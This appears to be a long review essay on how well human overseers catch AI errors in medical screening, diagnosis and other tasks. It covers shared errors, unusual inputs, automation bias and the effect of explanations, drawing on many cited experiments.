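Breast screening offers a fairly direct test. In Australia's national programme, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), experts reviewed 729 cancers and found that about a quarter were visible on an earlier mammogram that both radiologists had passed as normal. Two classifiers detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the rest. The classifiers also did worse when two radiologists disagreed about where a cancer was. For the better classifier, detection fell from 95.5% when the radiologists agreed almost perfectly to 90.8% when they agreed poorly.

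Some cancers are hard for both the readers and the classifiers to detect, but the overlap looks small. Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding a classifier to the two readers could find more than 80% of the cancers that would otherwise be missed. That estimate is probably too high, because the classifiers also detected nearly nine in ten of the cancers that experts could not see on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight. This suggests that the classifiers were given later images, taken when the cancer was easier to see.

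Other evidence suggests that radiologists and classifiers make different kinds of errors. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers that either a commercial classifier or at least one radiologist had missed while the other caught them. The cancers that the classifier missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that radiologists missed. Radiologists could therefore help catch small cancers that the classifier overlooks. But the study included only cancers on which the two disagreed, so it can't show how often both miss a cancer.

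Physicians' and models' errors seem to overlap more in general diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 2,133 written case descriptions that physicians had already diagnosed online. A physician working alone listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have stayed at 51%.

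Judging from the study's other figures, the low end of that range belongs to the most accurate model. It missed 34% of cases, and physicians working alone could have caught only about 30% of those. The least accurate model missed 54%, of which physicians could have caught about 38%. A better model would plausibly leave harder cases, on which physicians are less help. These models date from around 2024, and today's are much stronger, so the share physicians could catch may well be lower now. But the case collection may have left out very rare or difficult conditions, and the study provides little evidence of how physicians would do on those.

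Adding more physicians helped, and groups of five listed the right diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed. The groups found the diagnosis in 78% of all cases, so they were still more likely to err where a model had erred. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely than usual to put the same diagnosis first. Their disagreement can hint at the error and could prompt someone to order another test, whereas identical wrong answers would look like confirmation.

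Skin disease on dark skin can be hard for both judges to diagnose, and it is an example of a rare group. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed images of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. Dermatologists named the right disease in up to three guesses 38% of the time, and primary-care physicians did so 19% of the time. Both groups did about four percentage points worse on dark skin, although for dermatologists this difference could be due to chance. On their first guess alone, dermatologists did five points worse on dark skin overall and 20 points worse for Lyme disease, and those differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

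Classifiers have the same weakness. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that the AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes one test in which classifiers did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases, and another in which diseases missing from the training data were especially difficult.

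Doctors and classifiers probably both do worse on dark skin because it is scarce in what they learn from, which is image collections for classifiers and textbooks and training programmes for dermatologists. Experience seems to matter too, since primary-care physicians who reported seeing mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin. The studies used different images, so they don't show that doctors and classifiers fail on the same individual patients. But they are a reason to expect a doctor to be a weaker safeguard for the patients on whom the classifier does worst.

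More varied training data can fix part of this in the machine. In the test that *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes, retraining on more diverse images narrowed the gap, and Groh and colleagues built a classifier whose accuracy was similar across skin tones. Training doctors with AI could make the problem worse. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Novices who had AI help during training became more accurate, but their errors overlapped with one another's more than those of novices who had the help only while doing the task.

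### How private information lowers shared error

Zöller and colleagues gave doctors and models the same written cases, and Groh and colleagues showed physicians only an image, so the doctors in both studies had little or no information that a model could not also have had. A dermatologist in a clinic can also feel the skin, ask about tick bites and take a biopsy.

Facts like these reduce the covariance because a case that is hard to judge from the record can be easy for someone who knows more. In Meehl's broken leg example, which is an extreme one, the actuarial table is nearly certain to fail, but anyone who has seen the plaster cast can easily judge the case. In the earlier illustration, the clinician shared 12 of the model's 20 errors in the rare group. If asking the patient a question would let the clinician judge 6 of those 12 cases correctly, the ceiling on the catch rate would rise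 from 40% to 70% with no improvement in the model or the clinician's general skill.

Information that only the person has can help catch failures only if it bears on the outcome and the person knows how. A judge can see a defendant's exact age, which the PSA's top age bracket hides, but this helps only if the judge knows how age affects the risk of arrest. A judge can also see a defendant's nervous manner, but if it doesn't predict anything, acting on it will add false overrides without catching more failures.

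A second judge can also catch errors by understanding the same facts differently. The doctors who explained the asthma rule had no extra data about the patients, but they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. A radiologist who looks for the collapsed lung itself does not depend on the chest drain that helped the classifier. In both examples the person reaches the answer by a different method from the system's, the kind of diversity Littlewood and Miller had in mind. This advantage shrinks if the person sees the system's answer first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that a checker who reads a verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

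People also have to seek out the private information. Groh and colleagues asked dermatologists whether they would refer each patient for a biopsy. For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare and potentially deadly cancer that can look like an ordinary rash, the dermatologists' first guess was right ten percentage points less often on dark skin. They were also less likely to want a biopsy for those patients, although it could have provided information that was missing from the image.

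## Do people notice that an input is unusual?

A doctor who orders a biopsy, or a judge who asks one more question, often does so because something about the case looks odd. But rare inputs don't always look odd. Almost anyone would find a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms strange, but a 22-year-old defendant looks ordinary in a courtroom, even if the model was trained only on older defendants. To recognise that defendant as a rare input, the judge would have to know who was in the training data.

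### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people, recruited online for four experiments, to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, and most also saw a price from a simple statistical model. One version of the model used only two of the facts:

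price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula worked fairly well for ordinary apartments, but it ignores the number of bedrooms. It prices a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and one bathroom at $816,000, and the same apartment with three bathrooms at $1,516,000.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time, and then priced twelve more without feedback. The last two were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, and the model priced it at $1.1 or $1.2 million, depending on the version. The other was the apartment with three bathrooms, which had no true price because the researchers had invented it.

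People only partly corrected the model's badly wrong price for the real apartment. Their estimates were closer to the sale price than the model's, but further from it than those of a comparison group who had no model. The reported test statistic implies a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, which is fairly large. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the model did better than people without it, but they would have done better still by copying its price.

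Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect this is due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain it, since the comparison group consisted of similar laypeople.

### Showing the formula, and pointing out the oddity

Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its price. Those who saw the weights moved less far from the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment, even though the weights showed the flaw: bathrooms accounted for $1,050,000 of that price. The effect was small. The published variances imply a difference of about $37,000 on an apartment that the model priced at $1.5 million. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble the national level, found the same pattern, with a difference of about $6,700 on a price of $150,000. The results for the two-bathroom apartment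 were less clear. Seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but people who saw them gave less accurate estimates of the sale price.

The researchers' main explanation is information overload, meaning that people busy with a screen full of numbers may miss the strange layout. But participants also had to guess the model's price before seeing it, and their guess stayed on the screen. People who couldn't see the weights guessed too low for the odd apartments, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the layout. Those low guesses may, by luck, have pulled their final estimates towards a sensible price.

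In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. Showing them the model's weights no longer did any harm. Perhaps people look more closely at an apartment when they have to price it themselves. But this experiment also had a shorter practice phase and didn't ask people to guess the model's price, so the cause is unclear.

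The fourth experiment dropped the guess and showed half of the 800 participants a message in red text when an apartment was odd. The message pointed out the "unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights once again corrected the model less, so the guesses were not the whole explanation. The message moved people further from the model's price by about a third of a standard deviation. Among those who got it, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

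This is decent evidence that some people had overlooked the layout or given it too little thought. However, the message both pointed out the oddity and told people to act on it, so the experiment doesn't show how much noticing alone would have helped. The message also appeared only where the model's price was far too high. A real alert would sometimes flag a strange case that the system handles well, like the bone X-rays with metal screws on which a classifier did better than average. Some people would then presumably override a good answer, and this experiment couldn't measure how often.

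The visible weights did help the researchers, who saw from them that the model would overprice extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartments around that error. As with the asthma rule, the readable model was more useful to people looking for its flaws than to people judging a single case.

### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested inputs that look ordinary. They trained simple models on part of a dataset and tested them on cases from the rest. Two models learned only from defendants older than about 25. One predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and the other whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A third model learned to pick a person's profession from five options using longer online biographies, and was tested on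 short ones.

Each task had 1,296 online participants, who judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some got no help, some saw explanations only during training, and others saw the model's prediction and an explanation for every case. The table compares the accuracy of participants who got no help with the model's accuracy on the same cases. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first two tasks and 20% in the third.

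| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | Familiar (25 or older) | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| | Unfamiliar (under 25) | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | Familiar (26 or older) | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| | Unfamiliar (under 26) | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | Familiar (longer text) | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| | Unfamiliar (short text) | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people who had the model's help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, they roughly matched it for defendants. For biographies, they still trailed it, but by less than on familiar cases. They never beat it by a statistically significant margin.

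The table suggests that the gap narrowed because the model's accuracy fell more than people's did, not because human oversight succeeded. In the pretrial task, people with no help went from 7.5 points behind the model to 0.9 points ahead of it, even though their own accuracy fell by five points. They never saw the model's predictions, so they could not have overridden them.

People's answers also matched the model's less often for young defendants, by about ten percentage points in both tasks. Again, this is weak evidence that anyone noticed a problem, because in the pretrial task the drop appeared in every condition, including those where people saw no predictions. In the reoffending task, the drop was not statistically significant in two of the three conditions where people saw predictions.

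The drop in agreement suggests that people's errors overlapped less with the model's on young defendants. The accuracy figures for the pretrial task imply that agreement would have fallen only from about 54% to 51% if their errors had been independent throughout. The actual fall was larger, which means that the covariance of their errors went down. Less overlap should make people more useful as a backup, but it didn't help much here because their own judgements of young defendants were not far above chance. In the pretrial task, they overrode the model's wrong predictions about young defendants more often, but in five of the six conditions they also overrode its correct ones more often.

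With biographies, people agreed with the model slightly more on the unfamiliar cases, which were short. Liu and colleagues suggest that short texts left people unsure, so they relied on the model. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zhang similarly found that lay users relied on AI too much when decisions were hard. But people without help were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones, and more accurate people will agree more often with a model's right answers whether or not they trust it. Most of the extra agreement was with right answers.

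Liu and colleagues hoped interactive explanations would help people spot the model's mistakes. Participants could move a slider to make a defendant older or younger, or delete words from a biography, and watch the prediction change. These explanations didn't make people more accurate than static ones did, and they didn't reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group. Even so, in both tasks about defendants, people rated the interactive explanations as more useful.

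The sliders may have drawn attention to the wrong things. People who had used the interactive version of the pretrial task were more likely to say that age and the type of offence had most influenced their answers, and less likely to name earlier convictions, which were a better guide to the outcome. In the reoffending task they were more likely to name race and sex. Sliders also can't show when a model is making a prediction for a 22-year-old without having been trained on anyone that age.

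In a pilot study with 15 university students, participants tended to disagree with the model when its reasons looked strange. One questioned why a violent charge lowered the predicted risk of breaking release terms. Liu and colleagues think the pattern may be real, since people facing serious consequences have more reason to behave. Judging a prediction by its reasons can therefore lead people to reject a sound one, and it gives them no cause to doubt a prediction about an unfamiliar case if the reasons look sensible.

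We can infer little about real courts from the size of the model's decline. Liu and colleagues chose the age cut-offs to make the drop in accuracy as large as possible, and they balanced the test cases so that half of the defendants had each outcome. Their participants also saw only seven facts about each defendant and had no experience of judging defendants. A judge might know that young defendants behave differently, and would have other information.

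### When odd cases are mixed with ordinary ones

People who see only unusual cases can learn how much to distrust the system on them. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2024), in *Warnings and Endorsements*, tested whether people can also do this when unusual cases are mixed with normal ones. Online participants adjusted an AI's numerical predictions, which needed larger corrections when the input was unlike the training data. Participants who saw both kinds of case corrected them too similarly, and their estimates were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of participants who saw only one kind.

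People in the unmixed groups did the same job much better, so the difficulty seems to be telling the cases apart and changing habits between them. Real work is nearly always mixed, and a truly rare input might be one in hundreds. Labels that marked each case as typical or unusual cut the error by about half, and they helped even with cases just outside the range of the training data. But such a label depends on a recorded value being out of range. It would flag a 22-year-old in a model trained on older defendants, but it would miss a chest X-ray that is unusual because the patient has no drain, unless somebody had recorded that.

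When an unusual group looks ordinary, another option is to tell people in advance where the system does badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 participants who looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Descriptions of how the AI performed on particular subgroups of cases helped people identify its failures and also led them to rely on it more where it was accurate. A hospital could give its staff similar descriptions for groups it has tested, but they won't help with a weakness nobody has found.

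A general accuracy figure is a poor substitute because, as *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out, accuracy measured on one dataset can mislead people when the system is used on a different kind of data. Past comparisons between people and a model may not carry over either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a formula for combining human and AI predictions on all topics but one, then tested it on the remaining topic. On a set of forecasting questions, changes in the formula's performance sometimes coincided with large shifts in how the human and AI predictions were related. A hospital that has counted the errors its staff and model share on common cases should therefore be wary of assuming the same overlap on rare ones.

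### Would professionals do better?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laypeople with little at stake. The apartment experiments paid each person a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, so people earned no more for a careful estimate than for a careless one. A radiologist has better reasons to look closely and a much better sense of what a normal X-ray looks like. These advantages should help most with inputs that look strange, and less with inputs that are unusual only relative to the training data, because doctors don't learn from experience which patients the developers left out.

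*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) offers only a rough comparison because it tested misleading advice rather than unusual inputs. Misleading advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts, and from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, professionals kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for non-experts. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, professionals switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for non-experts. The tasks were very different, so expertise may not explain these gaps. Still, the professionals' resistance to bad advice seems to be at least partly a resistance to advice in general. That would protect patients from a classifier's failures on rare inputs, but it would also lead professionals to reject many of its correct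 answers.

The same study lowered the quality of an AI's advice partway through a task. People's performance dropped sharply, then partly recovered as they adapted. Doctors at a hospital that starts to receive many patients of an unfamiliar kind might adapt in a similar way if they find out which outputs were wrong. But a doctor who sees one such patient a year doesn't encounter a series of errors to adapt to.

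## Do clinicians reject wrong advice in experiments?

Researchers can test how clinicians respond to a system's errors by giving them cases with known answers, along with advice that is sometimes wrong. They can look for *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

A clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice may have trusted the advice too much, or may have found the case too hard anyway. To tell which, researchers need to know how clinicians do on the same or similar cases without advice. Some of the best-known experiments didn't measure this.

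### Cancers that the software did not mark

In the early 2000s, Taylor and colleagues tested software that marks suspicious regions on mammograms. They asked 50 readers, most of them radiologists, to examine 180 films twice, once with the marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013) and argued that the marks had helped some decisions and harmed others, and that these effects had cancelled out in the average.

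They measured the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by the share of readers who missed it without the software, and each reader's skill by the share of cancers the reader sent for further tests minus the share of healthy cases the reader sent. With the software's marks, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hard ones. Those six had caught about 40% of the hard cancers without the software but caught only about 26% with it, slightly below the other readers' unaided rate of 29%.

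The software had marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the hard ones, and readers probably took a missing mark as a sign that nothing was there. In two other studies by the same group, which included many cancers the software had failed to mark, radiologists found fewer cancers with the software than without it.

The 14.5-point figure is fragile because it represents about 13 extra missed cancers in 89 readings, and because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cut-offs for skill and difficulty after seeing where the effect appeared. Readers who do unusually well in one session also tend to do a little worse in the next, whatever tools they use. The team doubted this mattered much because their measure of skill was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers a reader found, but the correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08).

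AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer pilot study, which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool was wrong on 28 cases, missing 14 cancers and raising 14 false alarms. On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six.

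Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at these cases when they had the tool. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Those differences seem too small to explain the missed cancers alone. Some readers may have looked straight at a suspicious area and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

The tool's false alarms did no such damage. Readers correctly passed 39% of the healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they worked alone. The tool shows a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score may have been reassuring. On one normal mammogram with scores of 10% and 35%, six of the ten readers marked something for recall when working alone, and only two did so with the tool. (Everyone worked alone first, so a change in habits between the two rounds could explain part of these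 results.)

### Planted errors

In both mammogram studies, the errors were the software's own. Other researchers insert errors deliberately, which lets them control how often the advice is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81% and 25%, and for very experienced ones 82% and 46%.

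Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but part of that gap may reflect help from the right suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. If they would have rated 60% correctly, for example, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice.

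Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, did include cases without advice. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. According to Physician's Weekly, the clinicians saw two written cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with systematically biased predictions. Accuracy was 73% without AI and 61.7% with the biased predictions. This 11.3-point drop is a better estimate of the harm than the gap in the mammogram experiment. It is also much smaller, although the tasks were very different.

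Later trials used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half got unmodified advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Physicians who got the unmodified advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

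The average for the second group includes three cases with sound advice. If its physicians did as well on those as the error-free group, they still reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, or closer to 54% by the trial's adjusted figures, which show a larger gap between the groups. But they didn't always see the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

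The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap between the groups may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the advice

In these experiments, clinicians could catch an error only if they already knew enough to recognize it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would catch errors by observing their patients' outcomes. The researchers invented a rare disease and a drug so that no participant could have relevant experience. An AI had supposedly labelled each of 60 patients as highly or slightly sensitive to the drug. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

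In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. Whatever their label, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89% of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the other 30. On average, each physician therefore left about ten more patients untreated in the second group than in the first, and about five of those ten would have recovered only with the drug.

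In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians treated 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the rest. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The physicians in the first experiment had a better excuse. A typical participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates would typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance alone, so a physician could rule out a large difference between the groups but not a modest one. Physicians who followed the labels also saw less evidence against them, because they gave the drug less often to the patients who could have shown that it worked. The ratings in the second experiment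 are harder to excuse. Each physician saw roughly 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at about the same rate, and chance could hardly have made a useless drug look as effective as the physicians rated it.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the system may be sensible when a physician knows nothing about the disease and probably assumes that somebody has validated the labels. They also recruited participants online and relied on their self-reports that they were doctors. The result is still discouraging for rare inputs, because most of the physicians didn't discover that the labels were useless. They saw patients with the supposed disease one after another and got immediate, accurate feedback, conditions a real doctor would almost never have.

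### Following doubtful advice and rejecting good advice

Clinicians sometimes follow advice they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations in 21 short cases. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected 16% of the right ones.

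If every rejection of a wrong recommendation counts as a catch, the catch rate is 50% and d′ is about 1, compared with about 2.5 for the skilled overseer in the earlier example. The true catch rate could be lower, because participants could reject a recommendation without supplying a better one.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found a similar split between physicians' opinions and actions. Physicians tended to rate a language model's biased answers about patients with rare blood diseases as neutral or poor, but their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists were given wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19% of the cases where they had rated the scan correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow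 the AI. In those cases, the trainees failed at the last step of an override, choosing what to do.

Other clinicians make the opposite mistake. As Choudhury and colleagues describe it, a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists who classified images found that they relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but relied little on either and mostly kept to their own judgement. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians in that trial evidently left a lot of good advice unused. (GPT-4 is an old model now, and a current one would probably leave even more room for improvement.)

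Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative count in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, because they recorded each physician's answer before and after the advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's answers. Over 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

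The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of those decisions, or one in eight. The physicians' first answers were also wrong in 44 of the 92, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been independent of the AI's. They could have caught the other 48 errors by keeping their first answer, but they caught 31. Shared error therefore limited the catch rate to 52%, and deference to the AI reduced it to 34%.

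The physicians also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right, usually because they kept their own mistake. The AI alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians did with its help. Deferring more would have raised their overall score but lowered their catch rate.

### Explanations as a remedy

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians reject wrong answers more often when they can see the reasons behind them. They showed explanations to about half of their participants (226 clinicians, according to The Hospitalist). With the standard model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by 4.4 points compared with no AI, but the explanations did not significantly reduce the damage from biased predictions. In the study of rare blood diseases, physicians who saw the model's reasoning did not recover from its biased answers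 either, although that estimate is extremely imprecise.

Chanda and colleagues' study suggests that explanations can fail when cited sources seem to support a wrong answer. Physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Apparent support also helped physicians correct their own errors. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did.

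A source or an explanation can therefore help clinicians spot a wrong answer if its support is visibly poor, but it does harm when the support is convincing. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the contrast probably exaggerates the sources' effect. Wrong answers that seem to have support may simply be more plausible, and physicians who were already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously.

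Most studies of explanations don't measure whether clinicians reject wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. These features improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret in 38 of the 53, but several experiments found that some kinds of explanation led people to rely on the AI too much. If the AI is mostly right, an explanation that makes clinicians more willing to accept its advice will raise their average accuracy, even if they reject less of its wrong advice. The average gain can also be small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and only to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the regions that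 had influenced it.

Warning clinicians directly that a particular answer may be wrong looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so the traffic light may not explain the whole improvement. The traffic light would also fail on any case that all the models get wrong.

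### What experience protects against

Dratsch and colleagues found that very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones did, but still gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Experience helped most clearly when the supposed AI rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. Inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of how far such suggestions swayed readers, and very experienced ones scored 1.2.

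*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports the same pattern for false alarms about aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The three groups had only nine readers in total, so one unusual reader could have changed a group's result.

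Skill seems to protect less against a missing warning than against a false alarm. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the six best readers' performance fell the most when the early mammography software failed to mark hard cancers. The reason may be that a false alarm gives an expert a specific place to look and recognize harmless anatomy, while a missing mark gives no such guidance. This explanation fits the few studies that separate the two kinds of error, but none of them tested it directly, and Povyakalo and colleagues sorted readers by performance rather than years of practice.

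Senior clinicians may also resist good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could revise their own. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's answer less often (66% of the time) than senior trainees (84%) or junior trainees (80%). But when professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases, which is not clearly better than the senior trainees' 14 of 30. The published totals imply that junior trainees were right in only 8 of 48.

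Experience with the particular kind of case probably matters more than seniority. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had practised for more than ten years on average, but they behaved much like the laypeople in the team's earlier study, presumably because the disease was invented and their experience had taught them nothing about it. A doctor facing a very rare disease is in a somewhat similar position, although general medical knowledge will often help when the disease is real.

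### Frequent errors in experiments, rare errors in practice

The table compares the main experiments. Their results are not on a common scale because some compare wrong advice with no advice and others with correct advice.

| Study | Clinicians | How often the advice was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Povyakalo and colleagues | 50 mammogram readers | No mark on 8 of 45 easier and 11 of 15 hard cancers | Six best readers found 14.5 points fewer hard cancers than without the software |
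| Chen's team, in AuntMinnie | 10 mammogram readers | 28 of 60 cases | Detection of cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 cases, after 10 right | 20% to 46% rated correctly, against 80% to 82% with right advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | 3 of 6 cases | Accuracy of 61.7% with biased advice, against 73% without AI |
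| Qazi and colleagues | 44 AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 cases | Right diagnosis first in 76.1% of all six cases, against 90.5% with error-free advice |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | Labels meaningless for all 60 patients | Treated 89% and 56% of the two groups in one experiment, 78% and 37% in the other |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 cases | Accepted 50% of wrong advice, rejected 16% of right advice |
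| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | About 1 in 8 decisions | Caught 34% of the AI's errors |

In most of these experiments the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, which makes overrides look more accurate than they would be in practice. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, 77% of the advice people rejected was wrong. Suppose the same people had used a system that erred in only 10 of 1,000 cases, and had rejected right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the study. They would have caught five errors and overruled about 163 right answers, so only 3% of their overrides would have been justified. The share of justified overrides was in between in Chanda and colleagues' study, where the AI erred in one decision in eight and physicians made 31 helpful overrides and 67 harmful ones.

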